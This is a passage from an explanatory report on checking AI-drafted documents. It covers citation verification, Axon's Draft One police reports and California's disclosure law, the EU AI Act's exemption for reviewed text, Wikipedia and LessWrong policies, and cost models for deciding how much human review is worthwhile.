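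The timing of the second step is based on Deloitte's case, in which errors entered at the very end, during work that seemed to be only formatting. A thorough check a week earlier would have missed them because the reference list changed before the report went out. If AI edits the references after the check, even slightly, the reviewer should check them again.

DEWR's files contain a table that is a good model for this part of the work. Someone compiled it after the errors in Deloitte's report became public. It lists each citation in the report with a finding, a note and a link to the source. The entries for the first 44 footnotes include 32 marked "Accurate" and 13 marked "Review required". Of those 13, one cited a nonexistent book by Crawford, four cited works that the checker couldn't find, and eight had lesser faults, such as a wrong date or the wrong parliamentary committee.

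The table also shows how a check can be incomplete. For one article, the checker noted that the authors' names were wrong but didn't mention that the linked article had a different title. Comparing the same few details for every reference would catch that. More importantly, the table has no column for whether the source supports the sentence that cites it. Carney's article would pass once Deloitte had corrected the title, even if it didn't support that sentence.

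Software can do much of the second step. GPTZero's tool searches the web and academic databases for each cited work, and the company says it catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations. It also flags sound references that it can't verify online, so a person has to check those. An organisation that buys such a tool should test it on its own documents, because the 99% figure comes from the seller.

The third step is harder to automate and takes longer. A program that looked for the word "agents" would have approved KPMG's source on KPN. The reviewer has to understand both the claim and the source, and a long report may have hundreds of pairs to compare. A reviewer without time for all of them can start with quotations, figures, statements about named organisations, and anything that a recommendation depends on. For a case study, the quickest check may be to ask the organisation. If KPMG had emailed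 UBS or Transport for London before publication, it might have learned what the *Financial Times* learned afterwards.

When a source fails the third step, the reviewer should send back the whole sentence. If the reviewer returns only the footnote, the author is likely to find another reference and leave the claim as it was.

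## Rules that require a human check: police reports, published text and volunteer-run sites

KPMG and PwC wrote their own rules about checking AI text, and outsiders could not check whether staff followed them. Lawmakers and website moderators now set such rules for other people. California requires police officers to sign reports written with AI. The European Union requires a label on some AI text unless a person has reviewed it. English Wikipedia and LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, limit what contributors may have a model do.

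The rules differ on all five properties of a checkpoint. The last row shows what record each rule leaves, which matters because nobody can undo a change if the earlier text no longer exists.

| | California police reports | EU text on public matters | Wikipedia copyedits | LessWrong posts (2025 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The officer who prepared the report | Anyone the publisher chooses | The editor who wrote the text | The person posting |
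| Against what | Not specified, but the agency must record which footage was used | Not specified | The editor's own text and its sources | Whatever the person can verify |
| Minimum time | None | None | None | One minute per 50 words |
| Authority | Officer can change or discard the draft | Publisher decides what to release | Editor can refuse each suggestion | Poster edits, moderators can reject |
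| Record | First AI draft, user's name, footage used | None specified in the article | Every saved version of the page | None |

### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One is a product of Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can request a draft five minutes later. The officer chooses the recording and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest. If the department allows it, the officer can also speak or type extra details. A language model then combines the transcript and the officer's entries into a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words.

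The model works from the transcript, not the video. If a man puts a knife on a table, the knife appears in the draft only if someone mentions it, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the draft contains a bracketed prompt marked "INSERT". The software won't accept a report that still contains one of these prompts, but an officer can delete the prompt without supplying the information.

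The model can also pick up words that have nothing to do with the incident. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) reports that AI report software in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error, but subtler ones are easier to miss. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries that when people say "yeah" to show that they are listening, as they often do, a model could turn it into agreement or even a confession.

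The officer is supposed to correct the draft and then type their name under a statement. The default statement is that the officer has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches their recollection and is "willing to testify to the accuracy of this report". In one version of the software, an officer can copy up to half of the draft, in small pieces, before having to sign.

As an added safeguard, departments can turn on a setting that inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that the officer at least skimmed the text. But the experiments with planted targets suggest that practice at spotting absurd sentences may not help anyone notice a wrong name.

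Another setting requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moving words around counts, so an officer can meet the requirement and still leave a serious error in place. Many physicians left such errors in place when they edited faulty replies to patients. The setting also requires officers to make unnecessary changes to sound drafts.

By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest. This restriction probably protects people more than the other settings do, because it keeps the tool out of many of the most serious cases without relying on anyone's attention. However, a department can turn the restriction off.

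The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes AI-drafted police reports, argues that departments often don't use Axon's safeguards and that telling busy officers to check the output sets them up to fail. It compares the officers to Second World War B-17 bomber crews, who crashed more than 400 planes on landing because the wing-flap and landing-gear levers looked identical. Giving the levers different shapes almost eliminated the problem. Nobody has found such a simple way to stop people missing errors when they read a draft, but the comparison is a good argument against relying on a signature alone.

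### The missing first drafts and California's law

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One didn't save the first draft or any later version. When an officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the window, the draft disappeared, and the finished report didn't show which sentences the AI had written.

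Some departments couldn't tell which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for that text.

An Axon product manager had said at a panel discussion about Draft One that not storing the draft was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. Another Axon employee said that an officer who uses a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF answered that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of Axon's software and an officer. A court that needs to know which of them wrote a false sentence can find out only from a saved draft.

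California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, and Police1 reported that it would take effect on 1 January 2026. The bill became *Penal Code section 13663*, which requires every police agency to have a policy that reports written fully or partly with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". This is a stronger commitment than Axon's default statement, in which the officer vouches that the report matches their own recollection.

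The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI used. A Utah law passed the same year requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification, but EFF considers California's law stronger, partly because it requires agencies to save the first draft.

EFF had warned that Draft One couldn't comply with the bill. Axon has since added a setting that keeps original drafts, in December 2025 according to its guide. The setting is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. A related setting deletes each draft along with the footage it was based on. A department that keeps reports longer than footage would break California's rule by using that second setting, and Axon advises such departments not to use it.

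The law covers AI that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It doesn't appear to cover an officer who types a full report and then asks a chatbot to polish it, although polishing can also change the report's claims.

### What a saved draft lets a later reader check

Suppose a police report states that a driver admitted to drinking, but on the video the driver says "yeah" while the officer is still asking the question. With only the report and the video, a defence lawyer can show that the statement is doubtful but not whether the software or the officer introduced it. If the saved AI draft contains the same statement, the software misinterpreted the audio and the officer missed the error. If the draft includes only the driver's "yeah", the officer added the admission. A court might treat an officer who missed an error very differently from one who invented a confession.

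A saved draft is also useful when nobody has complained. A police department could compare a sample of drafts with the footage, count the errors, and check how many remained in the signed reports. If the drafts had 40 errors and the signed reports still had ten of them, the officers would have caught 75 percent. Without the drafts, the department would see only the ten, and it couldn't tell whether the officers had caught 30 errors or the software had made very few.

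Under the California law, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. This probably makes officers more willing to correct drafts, since it's harder for a lawyer to portray a correction as a change of story.

The record is still incomplete because Axon doesn't save the details that an officer speaks or types before generating a draft, only the fact that the officer provided some. If the draft contains a claim that nobody made on the recording, a later reader can't tell whether it came from the model or the officer. Axon could fix this by saving those details with the draft.

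When an officer leaves a sentence in an AI draft unchanged, they may have checked it or never read it. If the officer checks the draft against their own memory, reading the AI's version first may alter that memory. A saved draft can show what the officer read, but not what they would have remembered without it.

### Time saved, and the supervisor's second look

Officers have more time to check drafts if the tool saves them time elsewhere. Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said colleagues spent 82 percent less time on reports. KQED reported that in Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. But officers may have used the tool for simpler incidents, which would have been quick to write up anyway.

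In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by running a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One, which then ran on GPT-4, and 43 to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference between the two groups in the time from opening a report to submitting it.

The trial's main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, but the uncertainty was larger than the estimate because some reports stayed open for so long. The 732 reports that took under four hours give a more informative comparison. Among these, reports in the Draft One group took about two minutes longer, against a typical time of about 51 minutes, with a plausible range from about six minutes saved to ten minutes lost. A saving of 82 percent is therefore very unlikely, but a saving of five minutes is still possible.

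Adams and colleagues point out that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers also enter data on every witness, suspect and piece of property, which Draft One didn't do for them. Axon's newer Form One is meant to fill in these fields, but Techdirt reports that officers who tested it in Lafayette complained about errors. One said a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes.

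A supervisor usually reads the report after the officer signs it. In a later study, Adams et al. had 92 experienced supervisors evaluate 80 reports without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They rated those reports lower for accuracy but approved about 22 percent of each kind.

Ian Adams told the ACLU that the difference in accuracy would move an average report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. This evidence is modest, because accuracy was one of several qualities the supervisors rated and the result was barely statistically significant. The supervisors also rated how accurate the reports seemed, not how well they matched the footage. The approval rates are more worrying, because the supervisors were strict enough to reject most reports but didn't reject AI-assisted ones more often, despite their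 doubts about them.

### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers far more text than California's law. Anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. According to the European Commission, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026.

The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Act as exempting text from disclosure if it has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a newspaper can publish an AI-drafted article about a hospital closure without a label if an editor has checked it.

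The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rules took effect. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the exception requires a substantive review, and a cursory check isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes a material change after the reviewer has signed off. The guidelines define public interest broadly, to include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety, and scientific or financial developments open to public debate.

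The rule about late changes addresses what happened at Deloitte, where false references entered the report during final formatting. Under the guidelines, an editor who approves an article and then has a model shorten it would probably need to review the shortened version or label it.

Publishers have a strong incentive to review AI-drafted articles in name only. If a news site publishes 60 of them a day, checking each for half an hour would take 30 hours of work, while glancing at each for a minute would take one hour. If the site calls the glance a review, readers see the same unlabelled page either way. The site could honestly skip the review by adding the label, but it may fear that readers will trust a labelled article less.

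A publisher who does this breaks the law as the Commission interprets it, and PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, puts the possible penalty at 3 percent of turnover. But the finished article doesn't show how long anyone spent on it, so a regulator would have to ask for evidence, and Article 50(4) doesn't itself require the publisher to keep any. It also doesn't require a named reviewer, because a company can hold the editorial responsibility.

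There is still a good case for the exception. The duty covers edited text as well as generated text, so without the exception a carefully checked article might need the same label as one that nobody had read. Labels would soon appear on so many pages that readers would learn little from them. Publishers would also have less reason to pay for a review that didn't change the label. Readers who find a mistake usually need someone accountable to correct it more than they need to know which tool produced the sentence.

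These arguments all depend on someone having actually reviewed the text. A publisher could make that easier to prove by following California's example and saving the AI draft, the approved version and the reviewer's name. If a long article contains several errors and the two versions are identical, the regulator has good reason to ask what the review involved.

### Why volunteer-run sites care about effort

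A volunteer site doesn't pay its reviewers and can't hire more when submissions increase. Suppose five people a day each spend two minutes generating and submitting an essay, and a moderator needs ten minutes to judge each one. The moderator then spends 50 minutes on essays that took their submitters ten minutes in total. Before language models, a long and fluent essay usually took hours to write, which limited how many a careless person could send. One LessWrong user called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work" that AI use greatly reduces.

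Software projects have the same problem. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for turning source code into programs, receives changes from many people outside its core team. A draft of the *LLVM AI tool policy* would require contributors to review AI output themselves instead of leaving that to the project's maintainers, and to understand it well enough to answer questions, much as Alpert expects of engineers at Clay.

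English Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule in March 2026. It bans using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions that include basic copyediting. Editors may ask a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing and adopt some of them after checking, provided the model adds no content of its own. The rule warns that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text.

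A copyedit that changes a sentence's meaning is more dangerous on Wikipedia than in an ordinary essay because the footnote stays in place. If a source reports a side effect "in some patients over 70" and a copyedit drops those words, the footnote makes the broader claim look verified. The editor therefore has to check the new sentence against both the old sentence and the source.

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of a page, so anyone can compare two versions and restore the earlier one. But if an editor has a model correct a new paragraph before saving it, the page history contains only the corrected version. Saving the original first and then the corrected version would take only a few seconds and would let other editors see what the model changed.

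### LessWrong's minimum, and why it changed

In 2025, LessWrong told people who used AI as a writing assistant to spend at least about one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) quotes this guideline and explains what replaced it.

For a 2,000-word post, the minimum is 40 minutes. At 250 words a minute, a person could read the post twice in 16 minutes and have 24 left for editing. If five people a day submitted posts of that length, together they would have to spend 200 minutes instead of ten, which would make careless submissions much less attractive.

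However, moderators cannot see how long someone spent on a post, and an author can leave one open without working on it. Word count is also a poor guide to how much work a text needs. Forty minutes may be plenty for a personal story, but if a post cites 30 sources, just looking them up at two minutes each would take an hour.

In practice, the ban on AI style mattered more than the minutes. The site's team concluded that it amounted to a ban on AI writing, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones.

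The 2026 policy drops the minimum and instead sets requirements based on how the text was produced. If a model wrote the text or substantially edited it, the author must put it in a marked block that names the model. Light AI editing doesn't need a block, and neither does a person's own writing based on AI-assisted research. A team member put the boundary somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Software scores posts for signs of AI text outside the blocks and automatically rejects those above a threshold, even if they come from established users.

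LessWrong's approach is almost the opposite of the EU's. If a model drafts an essay on vaccine policy and a person spends three hours checking and correcting it, that work can remove the need for a label under Article 50(4). LessWrong still counts the essay as AI output because a model wrote the text first.

The difference makes sense because the two rules have different purposes. The EU's exception gives readers someone who is responsible for the text. LessWrong wants a post to work as testimony, so that "I was surprised by this result" means the author was surprised. A fact-checker can confirm the result but can't confirm that the author was surprised by it. LessWrong also warns that AI editing often changes the meaning in ways the author wouldn't endorse and can easily overlook.

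### Objections from people who write with AI

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected to the new policy in the comments. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in Nanda's own style, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have required AI labels on several of Nanda's popular posts, and readers might have taken those labels as a sign that the text was worthless. Nanda said they would have broken the rule or published elsewhere, and proposed that authors instead state that they stand behind a post as fully as if they had written every word.

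The site's team replied that light editing of dictated text was allowed and that these posts were fine. They rejected the proposed statement because, in their experience, people, including many of the site's most respected users, are bad at judging whether it is true of their own posts. Similarly, the heavy AI users in the essay experiment were satisfied with text that sounded less like them.

Another commenter also dictated posts and had Claude clean up the transcripts, and at first reported no unintended changes. After rereading the results, the commenter found them basically useless and started rewriting everything by hand, though they mostly blamed the lack of detail in their dictation. This is only one case, but it shows that an author can sincerely vouch for a text and change their mind after rereading it.

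Writers who use AI throughout their work also object that their posts don't divide neatly into human and AI blocks. A person may write a paragraph, take a phrase from the model, ask for a shorter version and then restore half of the original. The policy treats borrowed wording as AI output, but few people could say afterwards where each phrase came from.

The rule is also hard on people who write in English as a second language. A forum that wants clear prose but restricts the tool that helps them write it favours native speakers. August and colleagues' comparison suggests that these writers could lose many improvements along with the harmful changes. LessWrong still allows light editing, but someone who needs help with every sentence will soon need more than that.

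A label also has to be visible to be useful. LessWrong first marked its AI blocks with the model's name and a slightly different font, and one reader thought only the paragraph beside the name came from the AI.

The team allowed exceptions to the block for authors who had used AI heavily but could vouch for everything in the post. These authors could message the moderators before publishing, and someone would check whether their claim seemed right. This is fairer than relying on a detector's score, but each request again takes up a volunteer's time.

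## How much review is worth its cost

Every check takes time the reviewer could spend on something else. How much review time is worthwhile depends on how long the document would take to write by hand, how often the AI's draft is usable, and what happens when an error gets through. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated the time and cost of having an expert review an AI's work and redo it if it isn't good enough. The researchers work for OpenAI, which sells some of the models they tested.

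### Review times in GDPval

GDPval is a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, many with the reference files a professional would use. For the 220 tasks in the cost analysis, professionals reported that the work takes an average of 404 minutes by hand, which costs $361 at median US wages. Other experts graded the AI versions, and monitoring software recorded an average grading time of 109 minutes, or $86.

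Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time per task as:

M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes to produce a draft, R is the time the expert takes to review it, and H is the time the work takes by hand. w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's version to the human expert's. The expert always waits for the draft and reviews it. If the draft falls short, the expert also does the whole task by hand.

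GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task, and graders preferred its version 39 percent of the time. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes per task. The table shows how many times faster than an unaided expert each route was, so a figure below 1 means that the AI slowed the expert down:

| Model (2025) | AI version preferred (%) | No review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
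|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2 | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Counting the time to review drafts and redo rejected ones reduces GPT-5's speed advantage from 90 times to 1.12 times. With one try, the AI saves time only if the share of drafts the expert keeps is greater than the time to generate and review a draft divided by the time the expert would take to write the document. That threshold is about 28 percent here, but it is much higher for work that is quick to write and slow to check. If a letter takes 30 minutes to write and 20 to check, the expert has to keep more than two drafts in three for the AI to save time.

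The last column assumes that the expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the benefit, because a real expert would improve the prompt and review faster each time. But the calculation also gives every new draft the same chance of success. If a task is beyond the model, the expert could go on reviewing bad drafts indefinitely.

### What the estimate leaves out

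The estimate is harsh on the AI in one respect, because it assumes the expert redoes every draft that graders didn't prefer to a professional's work. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a professional's work, they most often rated them acceptable but not as good. Only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". An expert who redid only the drafts with those ratings would redo at most 18 in 100 instead of 61, and the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes.

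The review time is also uncertain. The graders ranked two or more versions of the same work, which probably took longer than reading one. But they only had to decide which was better, and a reviewer who has to find every error may need more time.

The tasks came with complete instructions, which real requests often lack. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time spent reviewing human work and the possibility that the human version is also bad.

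Above all, the formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft. About 3 percent of GPT-5's failures, or at most about 2 percent of all its drafts, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers missed half of these and each missed one took about 80 hours to put right, the lost time would cancel the whole saving of 44 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis omits the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

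### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal on these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert on 84.9 percent of tasks, GPT-5.4 on 83.0, Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.3. These figures include ties, but w doesn't, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

If an expert kept 84.9 percent of drafts and the times from 2025 still applied, the work would take about 175 minutes, 109 of them spent on review. Even if the expert kept every draft, the work would take about 114 minutes, so it could be at most about 3.6 times as fast as working alone. As models improve, review comes to take up most of the time, so it becomes the part that managers are most tempted to cut.

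OpenAI hasn't published new review times with the better scores. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports a related test as Elo ratings, which rank models against one another but don't show how many drafts an expert would keep. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a top score of 75.5 percent, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a different test of multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, so complex drafts from recent models still often fall short.

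### Adding the errors that reviewers miss

A fuller estimate needs the chance that an error gets through and the cost when it does. With AI, the expected cost of a document in minutes is:

g + r + (1 − p)(h + e_h L) + e(1 − d)L

Without AI, it is:

h + e_h L

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Time to generate the draft | 5 minutes |
| r | Time to review it | 30 minutes |
| p | Share of AI drafts the reviewer keeps | 0.7 |
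| h | Time to write the document by hand | 120 minutes |
| e | Share of AI drafts with a serious error | 0.10 |
| e_h | Share of handwritten documents with a serious error | 0.02 |
| d | Detection rate, the share of errors the reviewer finds | 0.6 or 0.3 |
| L | Loss from a released error, converted to minutes | 1,000 minutes |

All the example values are invented. The term with (1 − p) covers rejected drafts, which a person then rewrites by hand, with the usual risk of human error. The last term covers the errors in AI drafts that the reviewer misses.

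Writing by hand takes 120 + 0.02 × 1,000, or 140 minutes. With AI, generation and review take 35 minutes, and rejected drafts add 0.3 × 140, or 42. If the reviewer finds 60 percent of the errors, missed errors add 40 minutes, for a total of 117. If the reviewer finds only 30 percent, missed errors add 70, for a total of 147. The two methods take the same time if the reviewer finds 37 percent of the errors.

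With the same drafts, the AI therefore saves time only if the reviewer is good. In the Biro simulation, physicians corrected about a third of the faulty replies. If the reviewer here did no better, the AI route would take 144 minutes, slightly longer than writing by hand.

In practice, p and d are connected, because a reviewer who misses errors rejects fewer drafts. Allowing for this would lower the total for the poor reviewer from 147 minutes to about 143, which still favours writing by hand.

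### Which input matters most

With a detection rate of 60 percent, the result is most sensitive to errors in p, the share of drafts kept. The AI route loses its advantage if p falls from 70 to 54 percent, if writing by hand takes 87 minutes instead of 120, or if review takes 53 minutes instead of 30.

But those inputs vary much less between documents than the loss from an error does. A wrong room number may cost ten minutes and a wrong drug dose may cost a life. Changing only L gives these totals:

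| Loss from an error (minutes) | By hand | AI, 60% detection | AI, 30% detection | Detection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 122 | 76 | 79 | None |
| 1,000 | 140 | 117 | 147 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 320 | 531 | 831 | 81% |

When errors do little harm, the AI route is better even if the reviewer finds none of them. When errors do great harm, the writing and review times hardly matter, and the better route is the one that releases fewer errors. With these inputs, the reviewer would have to find about 86 percent of the errors in AI drafts for the AI route to match the alternative. The choice of which documents to review carefully therefore depends mostly on L, while d matters most in deciding whether the AI route is acceptable for an important document.

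The formula also shows when a longer review is worthwhile. Ten percent of the drafts have a serious error, so if each missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, raising the detection rate by one percentage point saves an average of one minute per document. Extending the review from 30 to 45 minutes is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least 15 percentage points. If each missed error wastes 10,000 minutes, a rise of 1.5 points is enough.

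An expensive error can be very hard to find. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client who had moved out of her home asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A reviewer who checked every sentence would find nothing wrong, but the answer left out that she would no longer qualify if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027.

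Organisations can time drafting and reviewing and count rejected drafts. To measure the detection rate, they have to plant errors in test copies or have a second person recheck documents that a reviewer has passed. Estimating L takes judgement, but a rough figure is often enough. If the break-even loss is about 1,900 minutes, as it is here with 60 percent detection, a manager only has to decide whether the loss from an error would be clearly above or below that.

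### Costs that fall on the reader

By this formula, dropping the review seems better. Every draft would go out, and the total would be 5 minutes of generation plus 100 minutes of expected loss from errors, or 105 minutes, compared with 117 with a good reviewer.

The formula counts only serious errors. The reviewer in the example rejects 30 of every 100 drafts. Six of those have a serious error, and the other 24 are too vague, padded or confusing to use. Without a review, these 24 also go out, and their readers have to work out what they mean. If that takes more than 50 minutes per draft, totalled across its readers, the review saves time after all.

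BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab define "workslop" as AI-generated content that "appears polished but lacks real substance", as quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40 percent had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents said they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each case, which BetterUp says is about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves.

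If the 24 poor drafts in the example each took that long, the process without review would take 132 minutes per document instead of 105. That is still less than writing by hand, but people who had no say in whether to skip the review would spend most of the extra time.

The survey's best-known result is a cost of $186 per employee per month. According to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*, the researchers based it on the time people reported and their stated salaries. If the $186 applied to every employee, the cost to a company with 10,000 employees would be $22 million a year, but BetterUp gives the annual cost as $9 million. The two figures agree if the $186 applies only to the 40 percent who had received workslop, which would make the average across all employees about $75 a month.

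The survey's other results suggest that a typical piece of workslop takes much less than two hours to deal with. The Decoder reports that respondents classified 15.4 percent of the work content they received as workslop. Someone who received 100 items a month would get about 15 pieces of workslop, which would take about 28 hours at 1 hour and 51 minutes each. If that time were worth $186, the rate would be less than $7 an hour. Respondents probably remembered the worst cases when they estimated the time, and ignored or quickly deleted many others.

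The cost estimate is also uncertain because nobody timed the work, and respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and how long the task would have taken otherwise. The survey has no matching figure for bad documents that people wrote without AI, so it can't show how much of the cost is new. Futurism noted that the survey was still running when the results came out. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, since its infographic on the problem ends by promoting the company's product.

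The estimate may also be too low because it counts only time. About half of the respondents thought colleagues who sent workslop were less creative, capable or reliable, according to Fortune (2025). If people then double-check everything those colleagues send, including the good work, the extra checking continues long after the original document.

Hanover Research ran a later survey in November 2025 for Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, published in January 2026. It covered 3,200 people at large organisations, all of whom used AI at work or were exposed to it. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, concluded that rework offsets about 37 percent of the time AI saves. Workday (2026) rounded this to "nearly 40%" in its press release headline.

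The method note defines time saved as each person's own, and time lost as time spent on poor AI output "received from others". The 37 percent figure is therefore closer to a comparison between what senders gain and what recipients lose, though many readers will take it as the share of their savings that people spend fixing their own AI drafts. The figure leaves out the time senders spend checking their own drafts, unless respondents had already subtracted it from their savings. It also relies on the midpoints of broad ranges that people chose from memory.

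Even if the Workday figure is right, AI saves people about six hours for every four they lose. An organisation could be better off overall while its most careful readers are worse off. A department that reports only the hours its writers save should therefore also ask the people who receive its documents how long they spend on them.

### Three checkpoints for one benefits policy

Suppose an employer's benefits committee decides that staff who have worked there for at least 12 months may claim up to 80 percent of their childcare costs, with a monthly limit. The personnel department uses an AI to draft the policy from that decision, move the eligibility rules to the start, and then polish the wording. If the policy is published with a wrong rule, staff might submit 200 incorrect claims that each take half an hour to sort out, or 6,000 minutes in total.

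A check that takes t minutes is worthwhile if the chance of a serious error is greater than t/(dL), where d is the share of errors the check finds and L is the loss from a serious error, in minutes. For a 15-minute check that finds 80 percent of errors, the threshold is 15/(0.8 × 6,000), or about 0.3 percent. If a later check would find 60 percent of the same errors anyway, the threshold for the earlier one rises to about 0.8 percent. In DELEGATE-52, 6.5 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents had a critical failure in their first round trip, which is well above both thresholds, although the edits in that test were harder than most office work. Three short checks are therefore easy to justify here.

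Before the first edit, a benefits officer compares the draft with the committee's decision and approves it. The officer then marks the passages that must not change, such as the 12 months, the 80 percent, the monthly limit and the word "may". After every edit, ordinary software can check that the exact wording of these passages is still there. For stronger protection, the software could replace each passage with a code before the text goes to the AI and restore the original wording afterwards. The AI couldn't reword passages it didn't receive, though it could still delete or move the codes.

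After a document is restructured, the officer compares the new version with the approved one. If the instruction was to move paragraphs without rewording them, software can match each paragraph to its original, and the officer only has to read those without a match. The officer also needs to check what each moved condition now applies to. If "This section does not apply to contractors" moves from the childcare section to the health insurance section, contractors gain the childcare benefit and lose health insurance, even though the wording is unchanged.

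Before release, the officer reads a diff between the polished document and the restructured version. Polishing shouldn't change the order, so the diff should be short enough to read in full. The officer also repeats the search for protected passages, checks any new facts, and opens the references, such as a link to the tax rules. No AI edits the document after this, not even to format it, given what happened at Deloitte.

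The officer saves the approved version at each point, so undoing a bad restructuring doesn't mean starting again from the committee's notes.

The same procedure would be excessive for a note about the office party, where the author's own read-through is enough. If an error in the note wastes 60 minutes, a 15-minute check saves time on average only when the chance of a serious error is above 31 percent.

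### Review everything, review by risk, or take a sample

An organisation with many documents has to decide how to divide its reviewers' time. Suppose it produces 1,000 AI-drafted documents a month. An error would cost 10,000 minutes in 50 of them and 100 minutes in the other 950. Ten percent of each kind contain a serious error, and a 30-minute review finds 60 percent of those. These figures are invented too, and the totals leave out the time needed to correct the errors that reviewers find:

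| Approach | Review (hours) | Expected loss from released errors (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 992 | 992 |
| Review everything | 500 | 397 | 897 |
| Review the 50 high-risk documents | 25 | 492 | 517 |
| Review a random 10 percent | 50 | 932 | 982 |

**Reviewing everything** lets the fewest errors through, but in this example most of the effort goes into low-risk documents, where a review takes 30 minutes and saves an average of six minutes. Reviewing everything makes sense when there are few documents or when almost all of them could do serious harm, as with replies to patients.

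It fails when there is more text than reviewers can read. The 500 hours would occupy about three full-time employees, and if the organisation has only one, that person will have to skim. They would then catch a smaller share of the errors, including those in the 50 important documents. If the low-risk documents were simpler, serious errors would also be rarer across the whole pile, and this could make reviewers miss more of them. Tate and Yang describe a longer-term danger, that overloaded experts resign and the organisation replaces them with junior staff who trust AI text more and approve it faster.

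Reviewing by risk does best here because it concentrates effort on the documents with the greatest potential loss. It also leaves time to review them more thoroughly. Spending an hour on each of the 50 documents would add 25 hours, and the extra time would cover its cost if the detection rate rose from 60 to just over 63 percent.

OpenAI's communications department uses a version of this approach. OpenAI says staff used GPT-5.5 to analyse six months of requests for speakers and build a way to score their risk. An automated agent can then handle low-risk requests, while higher-risk ones go to a person. OpenAI doesn't report how often the agent puts a request in the wrong group, which another organisation would most need to know before copying the approach.

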